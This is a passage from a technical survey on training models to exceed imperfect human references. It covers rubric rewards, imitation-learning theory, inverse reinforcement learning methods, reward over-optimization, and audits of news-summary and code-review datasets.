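The second row describes a dataset that mixes careful and hurried writers, where a developer could get many complete examples by finding the careful ones. The last row could arise if the criteria competed, as brevity and full explanation can, so that meeting some meant giving up others. Each criterion would be achievable alone, but perhaps no one could meet them all, and training could only change which three went unmet.

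The average rubric reward is 0.7 in every row, so the failure rate also depends on the pass mark. With independent criteria and a threshold of 0.6, about 85% of the same human outputs would pass. Some rubrics are also designed to be hard, so a high failure rate on them is partly a design choice. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model instructions for writing rubrics that include a rule of thumb that a response should fail about half the items. If outputs met each of ten independent criteria half the time, only about one in a thousand would meet them all.

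The argument also assumes that the criteria cover what matters. People write criteria for the faults they know, so a fault nobody thought of doesn't lower the score. Suppose the ten criteria for review comments omit truth, and 95% of human comments are true. If a trained model meets all ten criteria every time but only 60% of its comments are true, it still meets all eleven criteria, counting truth, 60% of the time, compared with 2.7% for people. But four in ten of its comments would lead a programmer to look for a bug that doesn't exist, which may waste more time than a bare question would.

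### When errors cancel

Imitation does not always have the ceiling that *Llama 2* describes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed how a model that only imitates people can outperform all of them. They consider $k$ experts, each with a distribution $f_i$ over answers and an average reward $R(f_i)$, and define transcendence as the case in which the learned model $\hat f$ satisfies

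$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

When every expert is equally likely to have answered any input, a perfect imitator copies the average of their distributions. Its reward is then the average of theirs, so it cannot outperform the best expert.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, can make it better than the people it imitates. Near zero, the model almost always picks its most probable answer, which works like a vote among the examples. Suppose every player in a dataset finds the best chess move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time, but with its temperature near zero it finds that move almost every time. If the players instead made the same mistake 60% of the time, the low-temperature model would almost always make that mistake.

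Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert it learned from ("transcendence") exactly when the most probable answers score higher than that expert's. This holds for a single expert whose errors are random. It also holds for a group of experts who are each reliable on a different part of the task and guess elsewhere, provided the test covers at least two of those parts.

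Researchers tested the theory by training 50-million-parameter models on Lichess chess games, using only games by players below a rating limit. Models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500 when sampled at a temperature near zero. A model with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass the players it was trained on. The stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, and the researchers suggest that too few of their remaining errors canceled out. For the 1,000-limit model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than five points in some positions.

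In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with text. They invented a set of facts, gave simulated experts partly wrong versions, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, but when it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert.

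Reviewers often make the same errors in their comments. If nine in ten write bare questions, a majority vote will select a bare question. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 usually means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which would reduce the full comment's probability from 0.10 to 0.012. A vote might remove one reviewer's mistaken variable name, but not a habit that most reviewers have. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

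Abreu and colleagues describe two further ways for a model to surpass its sources, both of which can work when many people share a mistake. The first, skill selection, requires people to write more about what they know. If experts $a$ and $b$ have rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ on an input, and probabilities $g_a$ and $g_b$ of having written about it, then the average of $(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)$ must be positive. A repository would meet this condition if its database specialists wrote most of the comments on database code. The second, skill generalization, combines knowledge that no one person has. If one source names a country's president and another gives that president's birthplace, a model may learn to answer a question that requires both facts. It might similarly combine one reviewer's habit of explaining problems with another's habit of proposing fixes. But imitation alone gives the model no signal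 that the combined comment is better, so a rubric or a human preference may still be needed to make such comments common.

### Formal results on beating the demonstrator

Robotics researchers have studied the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behavior and then trains a policy to maximize it. Many methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, so the policy learns the demonstrator's faults. To outperform the demonstrator, a method needs information about the reward that the demonstrations do not contain.

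Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer knows which features are good. They do not assume that the developer knows the weights. If $\mu$ is the vector of a policy's expected feature totals and $\mu_E$ is the demonstrator's, their algorithm approximately solves

$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\min_{w}\;\left[w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\right],$$

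where the weights $w$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. This is a game against an opponent who picks the weights that make the policy look worst relative to the demonstrator. The value $v^*$ is never negative, and the learned policy beats the demonstrator by at least $v^*$, less an approximation error.

A rubric with positive weights has the same form. Suppose human comments meet each of the first three criteria in the cache example 10% of the time and are always brief, while the model's comments always meet all four. The opponent would put all the weight on brevity, where people and the model score equally, so the model is guaranteed only to do no worse than people. If people were brief 80% of the time, the model would score at least 0.2 higher than them under any weights. The guarantee weakens if the true reward depends on something outside the features, such as whether a comment is accurate.

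In a driving simulation, the developers' features marked speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One demonstrator drove fast and hit other cars 1.1 times a second. The learned policy drove as fast but had 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, aimed for other cars and left the road. The learned policy drove at medium speed without aiming for cars or leaving the road. The algorithm produced the same result with no demonstrations, so this improvement came entirely from what the developers already knew. When developers don't know whether a feature is good, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero and makes the algorithm imitate the demonstrator.

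Rankings can replace this prior knowledge. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The method takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a neural network to score each moment of play, so that better demonstrations get higher totals. It then trains a policy to maximize the score. The method assumes that whatever separates the better demonstrations from the poor ones still matters beyond the best of them.

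T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari video games when given twelve ranked demonstrations per game, mostly from partly trained programs. It also beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games when crowd workers supplied the rankings, which matched the true order in only 63% to 88% of pairs. With novice human players as demonstrators, it beat the best player in three of five games.

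The learned score did not always extend beyond the demonstrations as intended. In *Hero*, the policy scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In *Pong*, the learned score was higher for long games without a clear result. In *Q\*bert*, the policy earned 32,346 points, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a tactic absent from the demonstrations. The learned score had extended poorly there too, so the high result was partly luck. These differences could be seen by comparing the learned score with the games' own points, but a developer who trained a review model on ranked comments would have no such count to check.

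Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition under which improvement is certain. They suppose that the estimated reward is a weighted sum of features whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, and that it differs from the true reward by at most $\epsilon$ anywhere. The learned policy beats the demonstrator if

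$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J^*$ is the best achievable true reward and $J_D$ is the demonstrator's. $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's features are from those of the best policy, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, so it can be zero for a single comment. Poor demonstrators leave more room for error. If the best possible comment is worth 1.0 and the references average 0.325, as they do when nine in ten are bare, a perfectly optimized policy is certain to beat them as long as the rubric's error always stays below 0.34. Against expert references that average 0.9, the error would have to stay below 0.05.

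"Never" is a demanding condition. If a fluent comment about a nonexistent bug scores 1.0 but is worth 0, the error is 1.0. Even if such comments are rare, the theorem then no longer guarantees that the policy will improve, though it still may.

The same paper introduced D-REX, which makes its own rankings by imitating the demonstrator and adding increasing amounts of random noise. It assumes that more noise means worse behavior. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this assumption may fail in complex tasks. It also points out that T-REX and D-REX fix their reward before training the policy, which can then reach situations the demonstrations never covered.

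Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, aim for a policy that is at least as good as each demonstration on every feature, which is a higher standard than beating the average. They assume that the relevant features are known costs, such as time or distance, and that demonstrators may give them different weights but never negative ones. A policy that matches or improves on a demonstration in all features is then no worse by that demonstrator's own standard. The proportion of demonstrations for which this holds is the policy's "superhuman percentile".

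Because no policy may beat every demonstration on everything, the method minimizes subdominance, the amount by which the policy falls short. For feature $k$, with policy behavior $\xi$ and demonstration $\tilde\xi$, this is

$$\left[\alpha_k\left(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\right)+\beta_k\right]_+,$$

where $f_k$ is the cost, $\alpha_k$ sets the sensitivity, $\beta_k$ is a safety margin, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. Poor demonstrations that the policy already beats comfortably contribute nothing, so they cannot drag it down. On a task of moving a computer cursor to a target, the method reached a superhuman percentile of 78%. An established method reached 50%, or 72% after the researchers cleaned its data.

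Whether one example dominates another depends on the choice of features. The full comment about the cache matches or beats the bare question on all four yes-or-no criteria. But if the developer measures brevity in words, the bare question wins on that feature, so neither dominates. The method also repeatedly solves for the best behavior under its current weights, which *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) calls impractical for many realistic problems. That paper trains a more flexible policy to reduce subdominance directly.

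### Telling excellent outputs from great ones

A rubric may separate good comments from bad ones and still fail as a training reward. *Chasing the Tail* explains why with the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each output by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose $u$ is an output's rank by measured score among the starting policy's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $q(u)$ is its rank by true quality. The average true rank after training is

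$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

The exponential gives the highest-scoring outputs most of the weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, an output with the top score gets 148 times the weight of one in the middle, and the top tenth of scores accounts for 63% of what the trained policy writes. The KL divergence doesn't depend on which outputs the score misranks, so the comparison is fair at each value of $\beta$.

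The next table applies the formula to a score that ranks everything correctly, one that reverses the order within the worse half, and one that reverses it within the better half. An untrained policy would average 0.50.

| $\beta$ | Correct score | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

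Scoring errors among the worse outputs soon stop mattering, but those among the better outputs first slow the improvement and then undo it, which is called over-optimization. In the paper's calculations, a score that ranked only the top tenth of outputs correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

If references that fail a rubric really are poor, scoring them in the wrong order does little harm, but scoring them correctly is also little evidence that the rubric works in the part of the scale that will control training. For example, a rubric could pass every check that compares bare questions with full comments and still favor full comments that report invented bugs over those that report real ones. If the references are excellent and the rubric undervalues them, the error is in the part of the scale where it does the most damage.

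The theory simplifies real rubrics by assuming that two outputs get the same score if and only if their true quality is equal. With a short checklist, many outputs of different quality tie at the top. A tie is less harmful than a reversal because it doesn't reward the worse output over the better one, but it also stops further improvement.

To break such ties, the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write a first rubric for each prompt. They scored a pool of answers from stronger models, took the top two, and asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them. It then added or refined criteria, and the process repeated. In a medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring answers to mention the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

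They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with each kind of rubric and used GPT-4.1 to compare the trained model's answers with those of a stronger version.

| Training on health questions | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating a stronger model's answers | 25.8% |
| First rubric | 21.7% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% |
| Refined on four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4% |

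In longer runs, models trained on the first rubric peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer. The refined rubrics were still unreliable for comparing strong answers. They matched GPT-4.1's preference in 47.9% of such pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

The researchers deliberately had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and judge the results, so that they could study over-optimization without a disagreement between two standards. The win rates therefore do not show that people would prefer the answers. HealthBench is a more independent check because its criteria come from physicians, and scores on it rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the most refined one.

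The method also requires excellent answers from which to learn what makes them excellent. Here, those answers came from models much stronger than the one being trained. A developer whose model is already the strongest available would have to find them among that model's rare successes or pay experts to write them.

### Checking scores without better human examples

Once all of a model's comments score above the references, comparing them with the references cannot show whether a comment that scores 0.9 is better than one that scores 0.8. Commissioned expert work can extend the comparison to expert level. If the rubric scores the experts below the model, the model may be better or the rubric may be wrong, as Li and colleagues concluded about academic writing.

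Outcomes can settle some judgments of quality, even above expert level. A programmer can measure whether moving the cache call reduces the number of queries, whatever reviewers thought of the comment. It is harder to measure whether a comment made code easier to maintain, since the effect may take years to appear and depends on many other decisions.

When outcomes are unavailable, people may judge better with help. Leike and colleagues propose training one model to help people evaluate the next, then repeating the process on harder tasks. A rubric is a simpler form of help that divides one difficult judgment into smaller ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about using AI to do safety research, accepts that this is useful when each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts still require judgment, such as deciding how much an experiment should count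 as evidence. The paper also warns that treating related pieces of evidence as independent leads to overconfidence. A judge that mistakes confident prose for understanding may, for that one reason, wrongly pass a comment on naming the problem, explaining it and proposing a fix.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether talking with an unreliable model helps people with tasks they fail alone. They chose tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided nonspecialists and the models of the time failed. Participants who discussed the problems with the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done without it. The researchers could measure performance because specialists can do these tasks, so the design can show nonspecialists moving toward expert judgment, but not whether assisted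 experts judge correctly on problems that no specialist can solve.

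## Audits of human reference summaries

Most research on news summarization has used two large datasets with scraped reference summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail pairs about 311,000 articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites published with them. XSum pairs about 227,000 BBC articles with the sentence that introduces each one. Around 2020, researchers began to grade these references as if models had written them.

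### Highlights from news sites

When Stiennon and colleagues tested their summarization models on CNN/DailyMail news articles, they also tested simply copying each article's first three sentences. Labelers rated the copied sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average for overall quality and the human references 5.54. The copied text was about 50% longer, and longer summaries usually cover more. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that the copied sentences would score 5.68 at the references' average length. This adjustment removed most of the lead, but copying still did at least as well as the human references.

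The bullet-point format probably does not explain the low scores, because labelers had instructions to care less about how smoothly the sentences ran. In 20 of 143 comparisons, labelers preferred the copied sentences by at least three points, while they preferred the references by a similar margin in only seven. The researchers read the 20 cases and mostly agreed with the labelers. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. Both faults make sense because the editors often wrote the highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset does not include.

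*Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) gives an example of a reference summary that never names its subject, the fashion model Alessandra Ambrosio. It begins "Mother-of-two, 34, snapped up to front Dafiti's AW15 campaign". In the study, crowd workers graded 50 CNN/DailyMail references and summaries of the same articles by BART, a model fine-tuned on that dataset, on a scale from 1 to 4. After the researchers excluded the fastest workers, 94 remained, about nine for each article. BART averaged 3.12 for relevance, against 2.68 for the references, and 3.39 for readability, against 3.05. The two scored almost equally for creativity, which meant using original wording.

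BART therefore surpassed the examples it imitated. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which exposed BART to a lot of better-formed text. Errors may also have canceled out, as they did in the chess experiments, because BART's summaries came from a search for high-probability text. T5, another model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, also surpassed the references in Stiennon and colleagues' tests, scoring 5.92 with summaries of almost exactly the same length.

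### Opening sentences from the BBC

XSum's references have a different problem. The dataset's makers removed the opening sentence from each article and used it as the summary of the rest. Any fact that appeared only in that sentence is therefore missing from the text the model has to summarize. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an article about a candidate for mayor of London. The reference dates the election to 2016, but the rest of the article never mentions the year.

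Maynez and colleagues studied 500 XSum articles, each paired with the journalist's summary sentence and summaries from four models. Three trained annotators read each summary, marked any words that the article did not support, and recorded whether those words misrepresented something in the article or added something new. More than 70% of single-sentence summaries contained unsupported material, although this figure is not specific to the journalists' sentences. Most of the unsupported material was added information, and over 90% of the additions were false. The journalists' additions, however, were often true. An annotator would mark the correct year of an election as unsupported if the article did not give it, just as they would mark an invented candidate.

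Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, counted flaws in the references alone. Two of the researchers independently sorted 200 references from each of three datasets into six classes, then settled disagreements with the third. In XSum, 54% of the references included people, events or other facts that were absent from the article, which the paper calls "missing" information. The figure for CNN/DailyMail was 18%.

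In Gigaword, which pairs short news passages with headlines, 44.5% of the references either had the same fault or were incomplete or irrelevant. One passage about an American rugby victory over Uruguay had the headline "London testing, please ignore." The two researchers initially classified only 68% to 73% of the references in each dataset the same way, so the percentages are approximate.

XL-Sum, a later and larger collection of BBC articles, has the same weakness. In a sample of its English summaries checked by hand, 37% contained information that a reader could not infer from the article. Sometimes the summary gave a full name or spelled out an acronym, and the article then used only the surname or the initials. This is normal in a news story, where the reader sees both the summary and the article, but a model given only the article has to guess the first name.

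Maynez and colleagues report that researchers have reached no consensus on whether an accurate addition is a fault. They argue that background knowledge is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary. A rubric that requires the source to support every detail would penalize a sports reporter for adding useful context. On this view, some of XSum's references fail because the rubric is too strict. They can still be poor training examples, because imitating them teaches a model to add names and dates whether or not it knows them. Although the journalist knew the year of the election, the models that learned from such sentences mostly added false information.

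### Summaries written to order

These audits show that many scraped references are poor summaries of the texts paired with them, but the journalists were not trying to write summaries that could stand in for the articles, so the audits are not evidence that people summarize badly. The same doubt applies to scraped review comments. Researchers have to ask people to write summaries to find out how well they do it.

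Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, graded the scraped references before commissioning new ones. For 100 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSum, three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The researchers then hired six freelance writers who had done well in a trial round. They paid the writers $4 an article to write summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter that updated readers on the news. Three writers summarized each article, and the articles included 50 from each dataset. Crowd workers graded 100 of the new summaries in the same way.

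| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped, CNN/DailyMail | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Scraped, XSum | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Commissioned | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Instruct Davinci was an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and its scores are averages over the two datasets. The commissioned references scored higher than the scraped ones on every criterion. People can meet these criteria when asked, so it is hard to blame the scraped references' low scores on an unreasonable rubric.

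It is less clear why the commissioned references were so much better. The freelancers who wrote them had passed a trial and had explicit instructions, and those who summarized XSum articles saw the complete text, including the opening sentence. A freelancer who took "2016" from that sentence would be reporting the article faithfully, while the original journalist's "2016" counted as unsupported. The study did not test these changes separately. But the difference in the task is a more plausible explanation than the freelancers' skill, since their experience was in blog posts, web page introductions and product descriptions, and it seems unlikely that they were much better writers than BBC journalists.

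The scraped references also affected models that saw them only as examples in a prompt. Without examples, Instruct Davinci's XSum summaries scored 0.97 for faithfulness. When the prompt included five XSum references, the score fell to 0.77, while coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. The model seems to have copied both the smoothness of BBC introductions and their use of facts from outside the text being summarized. Five examples from CNN/DailyMail, whose references were more faithful, barely changed the model's scores.

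The model no longer had a clear advantage once the human summaries were commissioned. Zhang and colleagues had six people compare 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a freelancer and one by Instruct Davinci, without telling them which was which. Both sets of summaries averaged just over 50 words. Overall, the judges liked the two equally, but they hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual judges had stable preferences, so the tie partly reflects differences in taste.

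One of the judges had also written summaries for the study, paraphrasing heavily. When judging, this person preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though those copied much longer stretches of the article. People may therefore reward a kind of summary that they would not write. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may benefit from this difference, though they did not test the idea.

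### How poor references distort automatic scores

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much weak references matter in evaluation. They ranked the models by the crowd workers' ratings and by ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that an output and a reference share in the same order. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

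Against the XSum references, the tau between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27. Without ties, this would mean that ROUGE-L favored the less faithful model in nearly two thirds of pairs. When the researchers used the freelancers' summaries as references instead, the correlation became much more positive. Both calculations used the same model outputs and faithfulness ratings, so the references caused the difference. For example, if a reference contains a year that the article does not mention, a summary that includes that year matches one more word but is less faithful.

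ROUGE-L, an overlap metric, worked better for the qualities that the references themselves had. Crowd workers found the XSum references fairly coherent, and the tau between ROUGE-L and coherence was 0.71. The CNN/DailyMail references scored best on relevance, where the tau was 0.72.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, used the human ratings that Zhang and colleagues had collected and found a similar pattern when they replaced the scraped references with summaries by two large language models.

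| References for XSum | ROUGE-L and relevance | ROUGE-L and coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Written by Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Written by Llama2-70B | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The new references made ROUGE-L a better guide to relevance but a worse guide to coherence. Model-written references may also favor models with a similar style. To reduce this risk, Xu and colleagues averaged the scores from both sets of references when evaluating small models.

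### Scraped and commissioned references since 2025

SummEval, a benchmark that Fabbri and colleagues published in 2021, allows a more direct comparison between scraped and commissioned references. It contains 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with the original highlights and ten summaries that crowd workers wrote following instructions. Experts rated the outputs of 16 models from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance.

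*References Matter* (2025) scored the original highlights against the ten crowd-written references, as if a model had written them, and compared the results with those of the older systems in SummEval and four more recent language models. On metrics that count matching words or phrases, the highlights scored lower than every model in all but one case. They did better on metrics designed to compare meaning. On BERTScore they came close to the recent models, and on BLEURT they scored higher than all but one of the older systems, but none of the recent models.

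This is weaker evidence of poor quality than the human ratings, because a good summary can share few words with other good summaries. *References Matter* scored human summaries from SummEval against the others for the same article, and the average ROUGE-L score was only 28.5 out of 100. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words, the best and worst human scores for a typical article were about 35 points apart, while the models' scores were less than 20 points apart. So the highlights may score low partly because human writing varies and because they are written as bullet points.

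Even when all the references are sound, differences between them can change how a metric ranks models. The same paper repeatedly picked one human reference per SummEval article at random and ranked the models by their ROUGE-L scores. The rankings from different draws had an average tau of about 0.62, compared with 0.86 for BLEURT. Using more references made the rankings more stable, but most summarization datasets still have only one per text. ROUGE still appeared in 79% of the summarization papers that the researchers surveyed from three conferences in 2023 and 2024.

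Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check summaries against their source articles. In one test, the model wrote yes-or-no questions about a summary and answered them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score was the share of answers that matched. In the other test, the model listed the facts in the summary and checked each one against the article. The researchers applied both tests to the reference summaries for 6,370 XL-Sum articles, to summaries of the same articles by seven automatic methods, and to the summaries that Zhang and colleagues had commissioned.

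| Summaries | Matching answers | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped, XL-Sum | 0.620 | 0.686 |
| Commissioned by Zhang and colleagues | 0.761 | 0.856 |
| Two sentences copied from the article | 0.798 | 0.879 |
| Six language models | 0.788–0.831 | 0.854–0.899 |

In Gilhuly and Shahzad's results, the commissioned summaries score 0.14 and 0.17 points higher than the XL-Sum references on the two tests, or 23% and 25% higher in relative terms. Gilhuly and Shahzad instead describe the difference as about 0.23 points on both tests. The comparison is also imperfect because the commissioned summaries cover different and often longer articles.

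The judge made mistakes too. Sentences copied from an article should agree with it almost perfectly, but they scored only 0.798 and 0.879. Those scores are a practical ceiling, and the commissioned summaries did well against it, especially on the check of individual facts. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the low scores of the XL-Sum references. When Gilhuly and Shahzad had the judge check the facts in each summary against the summary itself, where every fact should pass, it was slightly more accurate on the XL-Sum references than on the commissioned summaries. They attribute the references' inconsistency partly to their purpose, since BBC journalists write these sentences to interest people in the rest of the story.

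Researchers have since compared commissioned references with summaries from models newer than Instruct Davinci. Pu and colleagues (2023), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that people preferred model summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time. *References Matter* found a much smaller difference with GUMSum, a dataset that covers 12 genres and has human summaries written to set guidelines. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated five human and four model summaries for each of 48 documents, without knowing which were which.

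| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
| Llama3-3B | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |

The paper concludes that the models usually scored higher than the people. They did on coherence and fluency, but the human summaries scored above the models' average on consistency and relevance. Claude 3.5 matched or beat the human summaries on all four criteria, though its lead on relevance was only 0.04 points. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

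When outputs are this good, similarity to a human reference is a poor measure of quality. Across individual GUMSum summaries, the automatic metrics had little or no correlation with the students' ratings. Adding more human references did not improve the correlation, though it did on SummEval, where the rated outputs came from older and weaker models.

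## Audits of human code review comments

Researchers scrape the reference comments in the standard code review datasets from sites such as GitHub and Gerrit, where open-source projects publicly record each proposed change and what reviewers wrote about it. A program pairs each comment with the code beside it, and a model learns to write the comment when given the code.

Most audits have used one or both of two datasets. The Tufano dataset, which Rosalia Tufano and others published in 2022, pairs each comment with a single Java method. CodeReviewer, from the same year, pairs each comment with a diff hunk, which is a block of changed lines and the lines immediately around them. It covers nine programming languages and more than 1,000 repositories, and has about 118,000 training pairs. Neither dataset includes the rest of the codebase, the earlier messages in the thread or the author's reply.

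The makers of these datasets removed bot comments and used simple rules to drop others, such as very short comments that mention "pr" (pull request). For CodeReviewer, they also trained a classifier on hand-labeled comments. *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) argues that these filters miss many poor comments because recognizing them requires understanding both the comment and the code.

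### Nine criteria and four tests

Lu and colleagues drew their nine criteria from earlier research and from interviews with seven professional developers. Five computer science graduate students scored 100 comments from each dataset, and GPT-4 scored 1,000 from each. The table gives the percentage of comments that scored below 6 out of 10.

| Criterion | Tufano, students | CodeReviewer, students | Tufano, GPT-4 | CodeReviewer, GPT-4 |
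|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Relevance to the code | 31 | 48 | 29 | 12 |
| Explanation of the problem | 64 | 57 | 48 | 33 |
| Identification of the problem | 55 | 52 | 42 | 31 |
| Actionability | 46 | 64 | 41 | 34 |
| Completeness | 20 | 31 | 61 | 40 |
| Specificity | 34 | 35 | 37 | 23 |
| Exact location of the problem | 63 | 43 | 37 | 20 |
| Brevity | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the comments were short and readable, but many left out the reason for a change or a specific action for the author to take. GPT-4 graded the comments more leniently than the students did on most criteria, but much more harshly on completeness. Lu and colleagues suggest that people with limited time have trouble noticing problems that a comment doesn't mention.

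Two of the criteria fit human review poorly. One is whether a comment describes the location of the issue, which a reviewer has little need to do because GitHub displays the comment beside the line it concerns. The other, completeness, requires one comment to cover every issue in the code, but reviewers often post a separate comment for each problem. Low scores on these two criteria are therefore weak evidence of a bad review.

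The audit covered purpose, tone and context as well as quality. The students sorted the comments by purpose and found that 64% of the Tufano comments and 39% of the CodeReviewer comments reported a defect or suggested an improvement. Most of the others were social remarks, attempts to understand the code or meaningless text. Three of the researchers then checked tone and context. They classed 38% of the Tufano comments and 46% of the CodeReviewer comments as questions, and judged that 45% and 54%, respectively, required code outside the method or hunk.

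Only 3% of the Tufano comments and 8% of the CodeReviewer comments passed all four tests. The quality test may partly explain why so few did. If passing it required a score of at least 6 on every criterion, at most 36% of the comments in each dataset could pass, because 64% scored below 6 on the criterion with the most low scores.

| Test | Tufano | CodeReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a defect or suggests an improvement | 64% | 39% |
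| Is not a question | 62% | 54% |
| Needs no code beyond what the dataset shows | 55% | 46% |
| Scores at least 6 on every quality criterion | at most 36% | at most 36% |
| All four, if independent | at most 8% | at most 3% |
| All four, as measured | 3% | 8% |

The first three tests alone would leave 22% of the Tufano comments and 10% of the CodeReviewer comments. On these assumptions, the measured 8% for CodeReviewer would mean that comments passing one test tended to pass the others. The difference between the datasets may also be due to chance, since the figures represent only three Tufano comments and eight CodeReviewer comments, each from a sample of 100. The true shares could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9% for Tufano and 4% to 15% for CodeReviewer.

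Some comments that failed were probably good. One reviewer wrote, "Can we avoid change names of variable for now?", then explained that renaming would make work for people who maintain private patches and suggested doing it separately. Lu and colleagues list this comment as unsuitable for machine review, although it contains a request, a reason and an alternative. Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024) were more flexible about wording in *Code Review Automation*, accepting a model's "Can we use Guava's IOUtils here?" as equivalent to a human reviewer's "Use IOUtils instead".

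A rubric that rejects polite requests because they are phrased as questions is too strict, but even without the tone test, at least 64% of the comments would still score low on some quality criterion. Not all the comments that passed were valuable, since many dealt only with typos or simple syntax errors.

### Milder standards and lower failure rates

Tufano and colleagues studied where automated code review tools succeed and fail, using 2,291 Java examples from the test sets of three tools. Some examples tested whether a tool could write a review comment, and others whether it could revise code in response to one. The researchers inspected the examples and discarded 574 (25%) as unusable. The most common reason was that they could not understand the comment, which accounted for 281 cases. In another 182, the reviewer had not requested a change, as in "Awesome work so far, Eli!"

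In 74 further cases, the developer changed the code but did not do what the reviewer asked. Those pairs are bad examples of how to revise code, but the comments may be fine. For comment writing alone, the researchers' counts give 344 discarded examples out of 1,327 (26%), including 132 of 412 (32%) from CodeReviewer. These percentages are rough estimates for the full datasets, because the researchers deliberately sampled similar numbers of the tools' successes and failures.

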